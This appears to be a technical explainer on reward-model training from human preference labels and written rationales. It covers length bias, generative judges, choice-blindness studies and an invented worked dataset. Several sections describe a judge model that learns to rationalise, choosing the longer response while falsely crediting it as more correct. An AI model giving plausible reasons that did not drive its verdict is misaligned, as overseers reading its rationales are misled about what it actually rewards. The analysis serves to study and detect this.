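# Training reward models on rater rationales that misdescribe what drove the label

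## What does a rater's rationale add to reward training?

Developers of chat assistants train them partly on human judgements. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In some datasets, the rater also writes a few sentences about why one response was better, and since 2024 several research groups have used those sentences in training too.

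A rater's rationale may not describe what drove the label. A rater may pick the longer or warmer of two responses and then write that it was more correct. A reward model trained on both the choice and the rationale then learns from a biased label paired with a plausible explanation. Training on the rationale might correct the bias, only add noise, or teach the model to give plausible explanations for biased choices.

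### Labels, rationales and drivers

A preference label records which of two responses a rater preferred, and a rationale is the written explanation that comes with it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected both. A contractor, Scale AI, sent each prompt and its two responses to three to five annotators, who scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, said which response was better and by how much, and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. The researchers dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, leaving 7,118. A typical justification is about four sentences long.

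The annotators' guidelines put instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting and clarity. Annotators were also to penalise needless verbosity and, all else being equal, choose the shorter answer. One sample justification in the guidelines compares two accounts of photosynthesis. It describes both as correct, and its slight preference is for the longer one because of its style, formatting and additional facts. Few justifications in the dataset focus on style, though. When the researchers had a language model classify them, 61.4% discussed correctness or completeness, 23.6% verbosity and 5.9% stylistic qualities such as friendliness.

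Those percentages count the reasons raters wrote, which may differ from what caused their choices. The driver of a label is the property of the responses that caused the rater's choice, whether or not the rater names it. A misdescribing rationale names something other than the driver.

Suppose a user asks what the capital of Australia is and how long parliament has met there. The short answer correctly says "Canberra, since 1927". The long answer spends two paragraphs on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne and the design of the new city, and wrongly dates parliament's arrival to 1901. This is a conflict pair because the longer response is less correct. The rater chooses the long answer because of its length but writes "more accurate" as the rationale.

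### How a label becomes a reward

Most reward models learn from labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of preference. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the short answer about Canberra a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers the short answer and 0.27 for the long one. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. The rater picked the long answer, so this loss is 1.31, whereas it would have been 0.31 if the rater had picked the short one. The next training step raises the long answer's reward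 and lowers the short answer's.

Only the difference between rewards affects the probabilities, so a single reward means little by itself. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 1. In the HelpSteer2-Preference study, the best model's rewards for responses in one test set ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7.

In the second stage of RLHF, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the reward model overvalues length, this stage will push the language model towards longer answers.

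The formula has no term for the rater's reason. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a two-way choice carries at most one bit of information, so any property that goes along with the preferred option can explain it. In their example, a robot arm should pick up a box large enough for toys, and in every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue. The reward model can fit all the labels using colour alone, so when it later compares a large blue box with a small red one, it may favour the red one.

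In text, length can confound the label as colour does in the box example. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that when most of the preferred answers in a dataset are long, the reward model will probably come to favour verbose answers. A rationale is meant to identify the feature that drove the label. "Because it picks up the large box" points to size, and "more accurate" points to accuracy.

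### Two kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model gives each response one number and writes no explanation. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the internal representation of the response into that number. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Align* that such models overemphasise length and formatting partly because they compress many different judgements into one score.

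A generative judge, also called a generative reward model, GenRM or GRM, is a reward model that writes a rationale and then a verdict. Ye and colleagues' judge produces two labelled fields, one with a step-by-step explanation and one with the better answer. A judge is slower than a scalar reward model because it may write hundreds of tokens, while the scalar model uses only the computation needed for one, but a person can read the judge's rationale.

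Most developers of judges use outcome-only training, which rewards a judge for matching the label and leaves its rationale unchecked. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why this works less well for judges than in mathematics. Bad reasoning is unlikely to produce the correct answer to a hard math problem, whereas guessing between two responses is right half the time. Lai and colleagues define spurious correctness as the share of a judge's label-matching verdicts whose rationale does not match a reference rationale. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the judge picks the right response but credits its bulleted list, while the reference rationale cites its empathy.

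A rater who misdescribes the driver presents the mirror image of that case. The stated reason looks sound and the driver is shallow.

### Five ways to use a rationale

Human rationales, or machine-written ones standing in for them, can enter reward training at different points.

- **As an extra prediction target.** Just and colleagues add a second term to the preference loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the rationale, given the prompt and the preference. They apply it to a method that trains the language model on preferences directly and leaves the reward model implicit.
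- **As an input.** The model receives the rationale together with the responses, which is how several earlier robot-learning systems used language, according to Hwang and colleagues. New responses arrive without a rater's rationale, so a model trained this way must later do without one or find a substitute.
- **As a direction in the model's representation.** Hwang and colleagues convert the rationale into a vector and split the representation of each robot trajectory into a part along that vector and a remainder. Training then makes the preference depend mainly on the part along the vector.
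- **As text to imitate before the verdict.** The judge in the HelpSteer2-Preference study learned to reproduce the rater's justification word by word and to finish with a statement of which response was better.
- **As a reference that earns reward.** The judge writes its own rationale and earns more when the verdict matches the label and the rationale also matches the reference.

The last approach has drawn the most recent work, and its versions differ in how they combine the two checks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, multiply a score for the rationale by a score for the verdict, so a correct verdict with none of the rater's reasons gets no reward. Lai and colleagues give a reward of one if both the rationale and the verdict pass, and zero otherwise. Wang, Wang and colleagues reward the verdict and add a bonus for the rationale. Because few datasets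 contain human critiques, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a small set of them to train a helper model that writes checklists of key points, then apply it to pairs that have only labels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measure rationale consistency, the share of the human rater's stated points that a judge's rationale recovers. One test item is a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The rater preferred the second response and listed four points, including that the first response left out the product's name and exceeded the character limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also preferred the second response, but o3 recovered three of the rater's four points, while o3-mini recovered none and instead praised the response's emojis and clear labelling.

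All of these methods assume that the rationale accurately explains the preference. Hwang and colleagues claim that short rationales "carry exactly the causal signal the model is missing", and in the Tips example the rater's checklist is labeled as ground truth. Neither assumption holds for the rater who liked the long answer about Canberra.

### False about the responses, or false about the cause

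In the Canberra case, the rationale "more accurate" misdescribes both the responses and the reason for the label. The long answer has the wrong date, and the rater preferred it because it was longer.

These failures can occur separately. Suppose the dates were swapped, so that the long answer gave 1927 and the short one 1901, and the rater still chose the longer answer out of habit. The rationale "more accurate" would then pass a fact-check, but it would still misdescribe the choice because accuracy played no part in it. With the original dates, a rater might instead pick the long answer because they believe that parliament moved in 1901. That rationale would contain a factual error but honestly describe what drove the choice.

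The difference may matter a good deal for a reward model, although what follows is inferred from how the methods work and none of the studies above tested it. With the dates swapped, the rationale points to the property that developers want the model to reward, even though the rater did not use it. Similarly, if the annotator in the robot example had responded to red but written "large", the training method would still have steered the robot towards size, and the robot would have performed better as a result. With the original dates, the rationale attaches the word "accurate" to an inaccurate answer. A model that treats that rationale as true would learn the wrong meaning of accuracy, in addition to learning from a label that already favours length.

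### Correction, noise or rationalisation

Suppose someone trains one reward model only on labels driven by length, trains another on the same labels plus rationales that misdescribe what drove them, and compares the two on new conflict pairs.

If the rationales correct the reward, a reward model trained on labels and rationales will choose the shorter, correct response more often than one trained on labels alone. The answer key must come from a source other than the same raters, such as a fact-check, because a corrected model would look worse than an uncorrected one if scored against labels that favour length.

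If the rationales are noise, the second model will be less accurate overall, or will need more data to reach the same accuracy, but its errors will not be more biased towards length. Shuffling the rationales among the pairs should make little difference, because they carry no usable information.

Rationalisation means justifying a verdict with an acceptable reason that did not produce it. Here the judge would keep choosing the longer response about as often as before, or more often, and would cite accuracy as the reason. An experimenter could test for this by padding the short answer about Canberra with harmless sentences until it was the longer one. If the judge then switched its verdict and called the padded answer more accurate, its claim about accuracy would depend on length. A scalar reward model cannot rationalise in this sense because it writes nothing, though its preference for length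 could still grow.

One model could also show different results on different pairs. A judge might learn something useful about accuracy from pairs where the longer answer happens to be right, but learn an excuse for choosing the longer answer from pairs where it is wrong.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison using human rationales known to misdescribe what drove the label, so most of the evidence is indirect. Just and colleagues used rationales from language models, and Hwang and colleagues used rationales about robots. Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini-3-Pro write the reference rationales. For datasets that contained only labels, they showed it the label first, so it explained a choice it had not made.

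Two studies trained judges to imitate what human raters wrote, with mixed results. In the HelpSteer2-Preference study, a judge trained on full justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better response. The same kind of judge trained on only the labels scored 90.0, and the best scalar model trained from scratch on those preferences scored 92.7. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that a model learns why a response is better more effectively by working it out itself than from human explanations, but they caution that their dataset was small and the justifications free-form.

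Li and colleagues trained two models to imitate 12,000 human critiques. Qwen3-4B's average score over seven benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 61.4, while Gemma3-12B's rose from 63.1 to 65.2. Outcome-only training raised Qwen3-4B to 65.9 and Gemma3-12B to 67.4, but it used five times as many pairs. Neither study established what had driven the labels, so a lower score could come from rationales that misdescribe the reasons for the label or from accurate ones that are hard to imitate.

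## How do we know that a rationale misdescribes what drove the label?

A dataset contains the label and the rationale but not what drove the label, so researchers have to infer that, usually from many labels. They look for properties of the responses that correlate with raters' choices, or they change one property and see whether the choices change. Then they compare what they find with the reasons raters gave.

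### Finding the driver by regression

Psychologists have long compared the weight people say they give to each piece of information with the weight that their judgements reveal. The method is called policy capturing, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, bring it to ratings of AI responses. For preference labels, the simplest version takes the Bradley-Terry formula and replaces the difference between two rewards with a weighted sum of measured differences between the responses:

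$$r(A) - r(B) = w_{\text{length}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{accuracy}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} + \dots$$

A regression finds the weights that best predict the labels. In an invented example, every hundred extra words have a weight of 0.5 and being the more accurate response has a weight of 1. If the long answer about Canberra has 300 more words than the short one, its length adds 1.5 and its wrong date subtracts 1. The total is 0.5, so the regression predicts that 62% of raters will choose it. Without the extra length, the prediction would be 27%.

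Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran a regression of this kind on 900 texts. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less. If factual errors affect scores so little, "more accurate" is a doubtful explanation for many of those scores. This evidence is weaker because the crowdworkers who checked for errors missed many of them.

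Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each response and compared responses only within the same conversation, so neither the request nor how generously a participant rated overall could explain differences in ratings. Seven features were stand-ins for attributes, such as factuality and creativity, whose importance participants had rated in a survey beforehand. The other five were properties not covered in the survey. Features from this second group, including length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the stand-ins were.

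An association between length and ratings does not show that length caused the ratings. Longer answers often contain more useful information, and if a regression has no good measure of that information, the coefficient on length will include its effect. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer responses up to the point where repetition set in, as we would expect if raters valued content and not length itself.

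Length can also stand in for some other feature of style. *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preference labels for descriptions of emotion, tested simple predictors without giving them the text of the descriptions. A predictor given only the descriptions' lengths scored 56.1, while one given only which AI system wrote each description scored 65.5. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and the wordiest system's was 63%. In data like these, a researcher who measured only length would find that it predicts the labels, but raters would mostly be responding to something else about how each system writes.

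### Changing one property at a time

Experiments with altered pairs avoid some of this confusion. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to make a response longer without changing anything else, and then to shorten the longer version. They compared these two rewrites so that both carried the same traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and by majority vote they chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time.

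The alteration is a narrower test than the regression because it shows only how people react to length that adds little new content. In ordinary data, extra length usually adds some. People could dislike padding and still tend to prefer long answers because long answers are usually more complete.

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of models' answers by giving the models hidden instructions to be either cautious or assertive, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true rate.

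| Tone of the responses | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses had the most factual errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest in them, despite having instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The comparison is imperfect because cautious responses tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, and because the researchers had to leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. Neither problem explains why crowdworkers overlooked so many errors in the assertive responses.

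A rater's general impression of a response can have the same effect as its tone. In another test, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters form an early opinion of a response and let it influence their other judgements.

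These results suggest that a rationale can be sincere and still misdescribe what drove the label. A confident tone may lead a rater to believe that a response is accurate, and the rater may then prefer it for that reason. A rater who writes "more accurate" is reporting that belief, but the tone is still the driver because it produced the belief. This is an inference from the error counts, since Hosking and colleagues did not collect a rationale for each preference and trace it back.

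### Comparing the driver with the stated reasons

Chen and colleagues could make the comparison directly because PRISM participants also gave reasons. After each conversation, they rated how well their top response had performed on seven attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. These reasons followed the participants' own impressions of the response more closely than they followed the measured features. Length was not one of the seven attributes, so participants who chose a response for its length couldn't say so on this form.

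Part of the gap between stated priorities and ratings may come from poor measurement. People who gave an attribute high priority did not favour responses that scored higher on the text-based measure of it, but they did favour responses from models that *other* participants had rated highly on that attribute. A formula that counts words may be a bad measure of factuality, in which case a researcher who relies on it could wrongly conclude that an honest rater misdescribed what drove the label. Chen and colleagues also consider that people may lack insight into their own judgements, that a general sense of quality may make it hard to judge attributes separately, and that people may want different things from different requests.

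Participants whose free-text comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Participants' general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave length. A specific comment such as "too long" may therefore be better evidence of what drove a label than a broad one such as "more helpful".

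Datasets with written justifications contain mostly broad reasons. Besides having a language model classify the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications, Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords.

| Criterion | Keyword search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

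The order is similar under both methods, but the sizes differ so much that no single percentage means much. The percentages also depend on the length of the justifications. In the successor dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), guidelines limited annotators to one or two sentences, and the average justification fell from 483 characters to 215. A keyword search finds every criterion less often in shorter texts, even if annotators cared about it just as much.

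"Correctness" in these counts also includes completeness. When Wang and colleagues asked about narrower properties, raters discussed how informative the responses were in 63.7% of justifications and how truthful they were in only 16.0%. A longer answer is often more complete, so a rater who writes "more complete" may come close to naming length as what drove the label.

The word "helpful" is also ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may use it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. An annotator who prefers the warmer response and calls it more helpful may be accurately describing what drove the label, even though the analyst takes "helpful" to mean something else.

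Few HelpSteer2-Preference justifications mention style, and only 1.4% mention agreement with the user or a match to the user's writing style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance worked and annotators focused on substance. But the figures would look the same if annotators had learned from the guidance which reasons were acceptable and either withheld their other reasons or never noticed them. Guidelines can shape the reasons annotators give. In HelpSteer3-Preference, justifications for coding tasks mention complexity more often, probably because the guidelines for those tasks stress readable code.

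Asking for reasons can change the choice as well. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had first checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. HelpSteer2-Preference annotators scored correctness and four other qualities before they chose between responses, so correctness may have influenced their choices more than it would a casual user's. If so, some rationales that cite correctness are accurate because of how the task was set up.

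Response order is another possible driver of the labels. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of the HelpSteer2-Preference tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that whichever response annotators read last made a stronger impression. If the second explanation is right, order changed some of the labels, and annotators would be unlikely to mention it in their rationales.

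### Why a sincere rationale can be wrong

The best-known evidence that people can misdescribe what drove their choices comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and people described differences between the pairs. Because the pairs were identical, no difference in quality could have driven the choice.

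Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. In Chen and colleagues' summary, people explain a judgement using a theory of what ought to have influenced it, so their explanation is accurate when the theory happens to be right and inaccurate when the real influence is not obvious. If the same is true of preference labels, rationales should be fairly reliable when a refusal to answer or a failure to follow the requested format drove the label, and less reliable when length or tone did, though this extrapolates from judgements of stockings to judgements of AI responses. Hosking and colleagues similarly think that asking raters to justify their scores is unlikely to reveal their biases fully.

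Wu tested raters' explanations in a preference-annotation task by adapting an older experiment on "choice blindness". In that experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

In Wu's version, 50 crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After ten of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify selecting it. Four of those ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants failed to detect 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

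One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon. The participant defended it as "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness.

Language models then classified where the content of each justification came from, and Wu's team checked the classifications:

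- **The response on the page (42 justifications, 21%).** The participant praised something that only the swapped-in response contained.
- **The original choice (69, 34.5%).** The participant noticed nothing, or at least did not object, but wrote about the response they had really chosen.
- **Neither (71, 35.5%).** These were vague remarks such as "Good response. I like it".
- **Detected (18, 9%).** The participant said that this was not the response they had selected.

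In the 42 justifications in the first group, participants praised content from the response they had rejected, so these justifications cannot describe what drove the choice. Yet undetected justifications were similar to ordinary ones in length and writing time. A specific, fluent rationale is therefore weak evidence that its stated reason drove the label.

The experiment does not show how often raters misdescribe ordinary choices. Wu's participants defended a choice they had not made, after the page had misinformed them about it, whereas an ordinary rater explains a real choice, often with both responses still on the screen. The 69 justifications that match the original choice also suggest that many participants remembered something about why they had made it. Those justifications could still be wrong about what drove the choice, since a participant could remember the chosen response well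 and misjudge what made it appealing.

The 91% figure probably also overstates how many people were fooled. Participants counted as detecting a swap only if they mentioned it in their justification, and some who hadn't mentioned it described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the participants' preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. The sample was also small.

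### Biased reward models and unbiased raters

Bharadwaj and colleagues have evidence against inferring what drove raters' labels from the reward model alone. Even if a model trained on human labels favours long responses, the raters may not have, and those who wrote "more accurate" may have correctly described what drove their labels.

Along with length, they altered list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they calculated how strongly its amount correlated with people's choices and with a reward model's choices on the same pairs. On average, people slightly disliked these features (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). On the length pairs, reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

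The reward models' preference data had modest imbalances. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues think a reward model can turn small regularities like these into strong preferences. If so, some of the bias would come from training, and a rater who honestly wrote "more accurate" could have contributed to a dataset that produced a model that favors long responses.

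The comparison does not show that human raters in general are free of these biases. The averages hide differences between features; people favoured lists, for instance, about as often as the reward models did. The people who judged the altered pairs also had not labelled the training data, and they were told to pay close attention and justify their choices in detail, which may have made them less likely to favour padded responses. In the PRISM ratings, which came directly from people, longer responses did tend to score higher.

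Those detailed justifications could help show when a rationale misdescribes what drove the label, because Bharadwaj and colleagues knew which property they had altered in each pair and had a written reason for each choice. But they published no analysis of the reasons.

### From many labels to one

Even when we have measured a driver's effect well, we can't be sure which individual labels it decided. In the version of the Canberra example where the long answer has the correct date, the invented weights from above add 1.5 for length and 1 for accuracy, so the formula predicts that 92 of every 100 raters will choose the long answer. If the two answers were the same length, 73 would still choose it. Assuming extra length never puts anyone off, it made the difference for 19 of the 92. All 92 could write "more accurate", and the regression can't identify the 19.

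Knowing more about the individual rater helps only a little. Chen and colleagues found that people differ consistently in how much weight they give length, but with a median of six conversations per person, they could estimate those weights only poorly. Some labels may not reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators sometimes answer only because the task requires it, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

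An experimenter can know what drives the label by choosing the labeling rule in advance. If a program always labels the longer response as better, a rationale that credits accuracy misdescribes what drove the label, even when the longer response is more accurate.

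## What should a model learn from a length-driven label and a correctness rationale?

The dataset below is invented for illustration. Because we fix the raters' habits in advance, we can calculate what each training method would learn. The conclusions we draw from it are inferences about the methods, not experimental results.

The dataset has 1,000 pairs. In 600 of them, the longer response is also more correct, and raters choose it 95% of the time. The other 400 are conflict pairs, like the two answers about Canberra, where the shorter response is more correct. Raters choose the longer response in 80% of these. Whichever response they choose, they write "the chosen one is more correct".

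| | Pairs | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | Rationale true | Rationale false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is more correct | 600 | 570 | 30 | 570 | 30 |
| Longer response is less correct | 400 | 320 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 890 | 110 | 650 | 350 |

These raters care somewhat about correctness, since they choose the longer response less often when it is wrong. Their rationale is true of the responses in 650 cases and false in 350. Many of the 650 true rationales still misdescribe what drove the label, because the rater would have chosen the longer response whether or not it was correct.

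### Training on labels alone

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first response. Training a reward model is therefore "logistic regression on reward differences", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Suppose the reward model can see only which response is longer and which is more correct. Let *L* be +1 if response A is the longer one and −1 if B is, and let *C* do the same for correctness:

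$$r(A) - r(B) = b \cdot L + c \cdot C$$

Call the longer response A in every pair, so that *L* is always +1. *C* is then +1 in the first group and −1 in the conflict pairs, and the raters' choices give one equation for each group:

$$b + c = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94 \qquad\qquad b - c = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Adding the equations and halving the result gives a length weight *b* of about 2.17. Subtracting them and halving gives a correctness weight *c* of about 0.78. This model predicts that 90% of raters will choose the longer of two equally correct responses, and that 69% will choose the more correct of two equally long responses.

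The model reproduces the raters' probabilities exactly, but it is more biased than the raters when a developer uses it to pick winners. The longer response has the higher reward in every pair, so the model always picks it. Its picks match 89% of the labels but are the more correct response only 60% of the time. In conflict pairs, raters chose the more correct response 20% of the time, while the model never does. A language model trained against this reward would also gain nearly three times as much reward from writing the longer response as from writing the more correct one.

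Researchers fit similar regressions to real votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes votes from Compar:IA, a French arena where users vote between models. Its regression uses the same +1 and −1 coding to mark which model wrote each response, and adds the differences in presentation features such as length. In the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues found that, with other measured features held constant, participants rated a response 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of extra length and 3.69 points higher for each standard deviation of relevance to the request. They had no independent check of factual correctness, so their regression has no real counterpart to *c*.

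Separating the two weights requires the conflict pairs, because the first group reveals only their sum. *JudgmentBench* (2026) varied the quality of its outputs by design, but the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of the human comparisons, leaving about seven conflict pairs per 1,000. The annotators preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, but those votes can't show whether they responded to quality or length. The researchers then reversed the lengths and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again, but rewriting an output to a new length may change its quality too, so they still could not separate the two effects.

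### Imitating the rationale before the verdict

Now suppose that a generative judge learns to write the rater's sentence and then the verdict. It can write "the longer one is more correct" or "the shorter one is more correct". Its probability of reaching a verdict is the sum over the possible rationales:

$$P(\text{verdict}) = \sum_{\text{rationales}} P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{rationale}) \times P(\text{rationale})$$

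In the training data, the verdict always goes to the response described as more correct in the rationale. For a conflict pair, the judge's probability of choosing the longer response is therefore 1 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20, or 0.80. A judge trained on the labels alone would have the same probability of choosing it.

The preference for length now affects which response the judge calls correct. Ye and colleagues argue that training on rationales weakens the effect of a dataset's bias on the verdict by spreading the bias between the rationale and the verdict. Here, all of the bias goes into the rationale, which then determines the verdict. The judge makes a false claim about correctness in 80% of the 400 conflict pairs if it samples its answers, and in all of them if it always gives its most probable answer.

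The padding test for rationalisation would detect this. Padding the short, correct response until it was the longer one would move the pair into the first group and raise the judge's probability of calling that response more correct from 20% to 95%. Someone who read only the rationales would think the judge always decides on correctness.

Other ways of using the rationale do no better with this dataset. Just and colleagues' extra prediction target would soon stop teaching the model anything, because the rationale is perfectly predictable from the preference. If the model receives the rationale as an input, it can identify the winner without using the responses. A bonus for matching the rater's rationale, like the one Wang and colleagues use, would go to exactly the same verdicts as the reward for matching the label.

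### Rewarding only a fixed measure of correctness

A developer might take the raters at their word and let the reward depend only on correctness. Suppose a fact-checker who never sees the labels decides which response in each pair is more correct. The reward difference is now *c* · *C*, with no term for length. Raters chose the more correct response in 650 of the 1,000 pairs, so the weight is

$$c = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62$$

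This reward model picks the more correct response every time, including in all the conflict pairs. The fact-checker makes this possible, since the rationale is used only to identify which property to measure.

The correction also depends on how often the more correct response is longer, because length still affects the labels when the model leaves it out. Raters here choose the more correct response 95% of the time when it is longer and 20% of the time when it is shorter. If the more correct response were longer in only 40% of pairs, raters would choose it half the time overall, and the correctness weight would be zero. Below 40%, the weight would be negative, and the model would learn to reward the less correct response.

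With the original 600 and 400 pairs, the corrected model is right about every pair but agrees with only 65% of the raters' labels, compared with 89% before. A developer who tested it on labels held back from the same dataset would conclude that the correction had failed. The breakdown would look like this:

| Pairs in which raters chose | Labels-only model agrees | Corrected model agrees |
|---|---|---|
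| The longer response (890) | 100% | 64% |
| The shorter response (110) | 0% | 73% |

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a pattern like this in real data. They trained a small model to predict the reward from length alone, then trained the reward model to fit the labels while keeping its rewards as uncorrelated as possible with those predictions. On a test set from Anthropic's public preference data, accuracy fell where raters had chosen the longer response, rose where they had chosen the shorter one, and dropped slightly overall. The researchers say the model had discarded a shortcut and was no worse at judging quality, noting that ranking by length alone would score 100% on the pairs where the chosen response is longer.

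That explanation is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the labels. Some of the longer responses that raters chose were presumably better, and overcorrecting for length would lower accuracy by making the model prefer the worse response in some of those pairs. The longer response won in 58% of the test pairs, compared with 89% in the invented dataset, so correcting for length should lower overall accuracy by much less than 24 points.

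In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared several corrections that need no retraining. One subtracts a fixed amount of reward per character. Another, local regression, compares responses of similar length to estimate how much of the reward comes from length, then subtracts that amount. Their own method finds the neurons whose activity tracks length or four other surface features and replaces that activity with its median value. They tested the corrections on the reward model FsfairX using RM-Bench, where the more stylish response is right on the Easy split and wrong on the Hard split.

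| FsfairX on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neuron method | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Local regression left the overall score almost unchanged but reversed the gap between the splits. A model that ignored style would score about the same on both, so this looks like an overcorrection. The neuron method avoided the loss on the Easy split, but for this model it didn't help on the Hard split.

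The same length penalty can raise or lower the overall score, depending on who or what supplies the answers. On RewardBench, it raised FsfairX from 86.7 to 89.7. Shinoda and colleagues also used each version of the reward model to label preferences for training a Llama model, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the Llama model's answers with its own. The penalty lowered the plain win rate from 49.7% to 46.9% but raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.8% to 44.0%. The answers had become about a fifth shorter, so whether a developer would call the correction a success depends on which win rate they use.

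Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models by training them further on altered pairs that penalised length, vagueness and jargon together. The models then chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% and closer to the human rate, while their RewardBench scores fell by only about 0.9% on average. One possible explanation, based on the invented dataset, is that a correction should reduce accuracy only slightly when the test answers depend little on length.

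### A "correctness" direction that training can change

The fact-checker's measure was fixed before training. A developer without such a measure might give the reward model an internal direction called "correctness", let only that direction affect the reward, and train the model to place responses along it. If the raters' labels are the only training signal, the direction will encode whatever predicts them best, regardless of its name.

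The average loss over the 1,000 pairs shows what that is. Guessing at random would give a loss of 0.693.

| What the "correctness" direction encodes | Average loss | Agrees with raters' labels | Picks the more correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.647 | 65% | 100% |
| Length only | 0.347 | 89% | 60% |
| Both, with weights of 2.17 and 0.78 | 0.319 | 89% | 60% |

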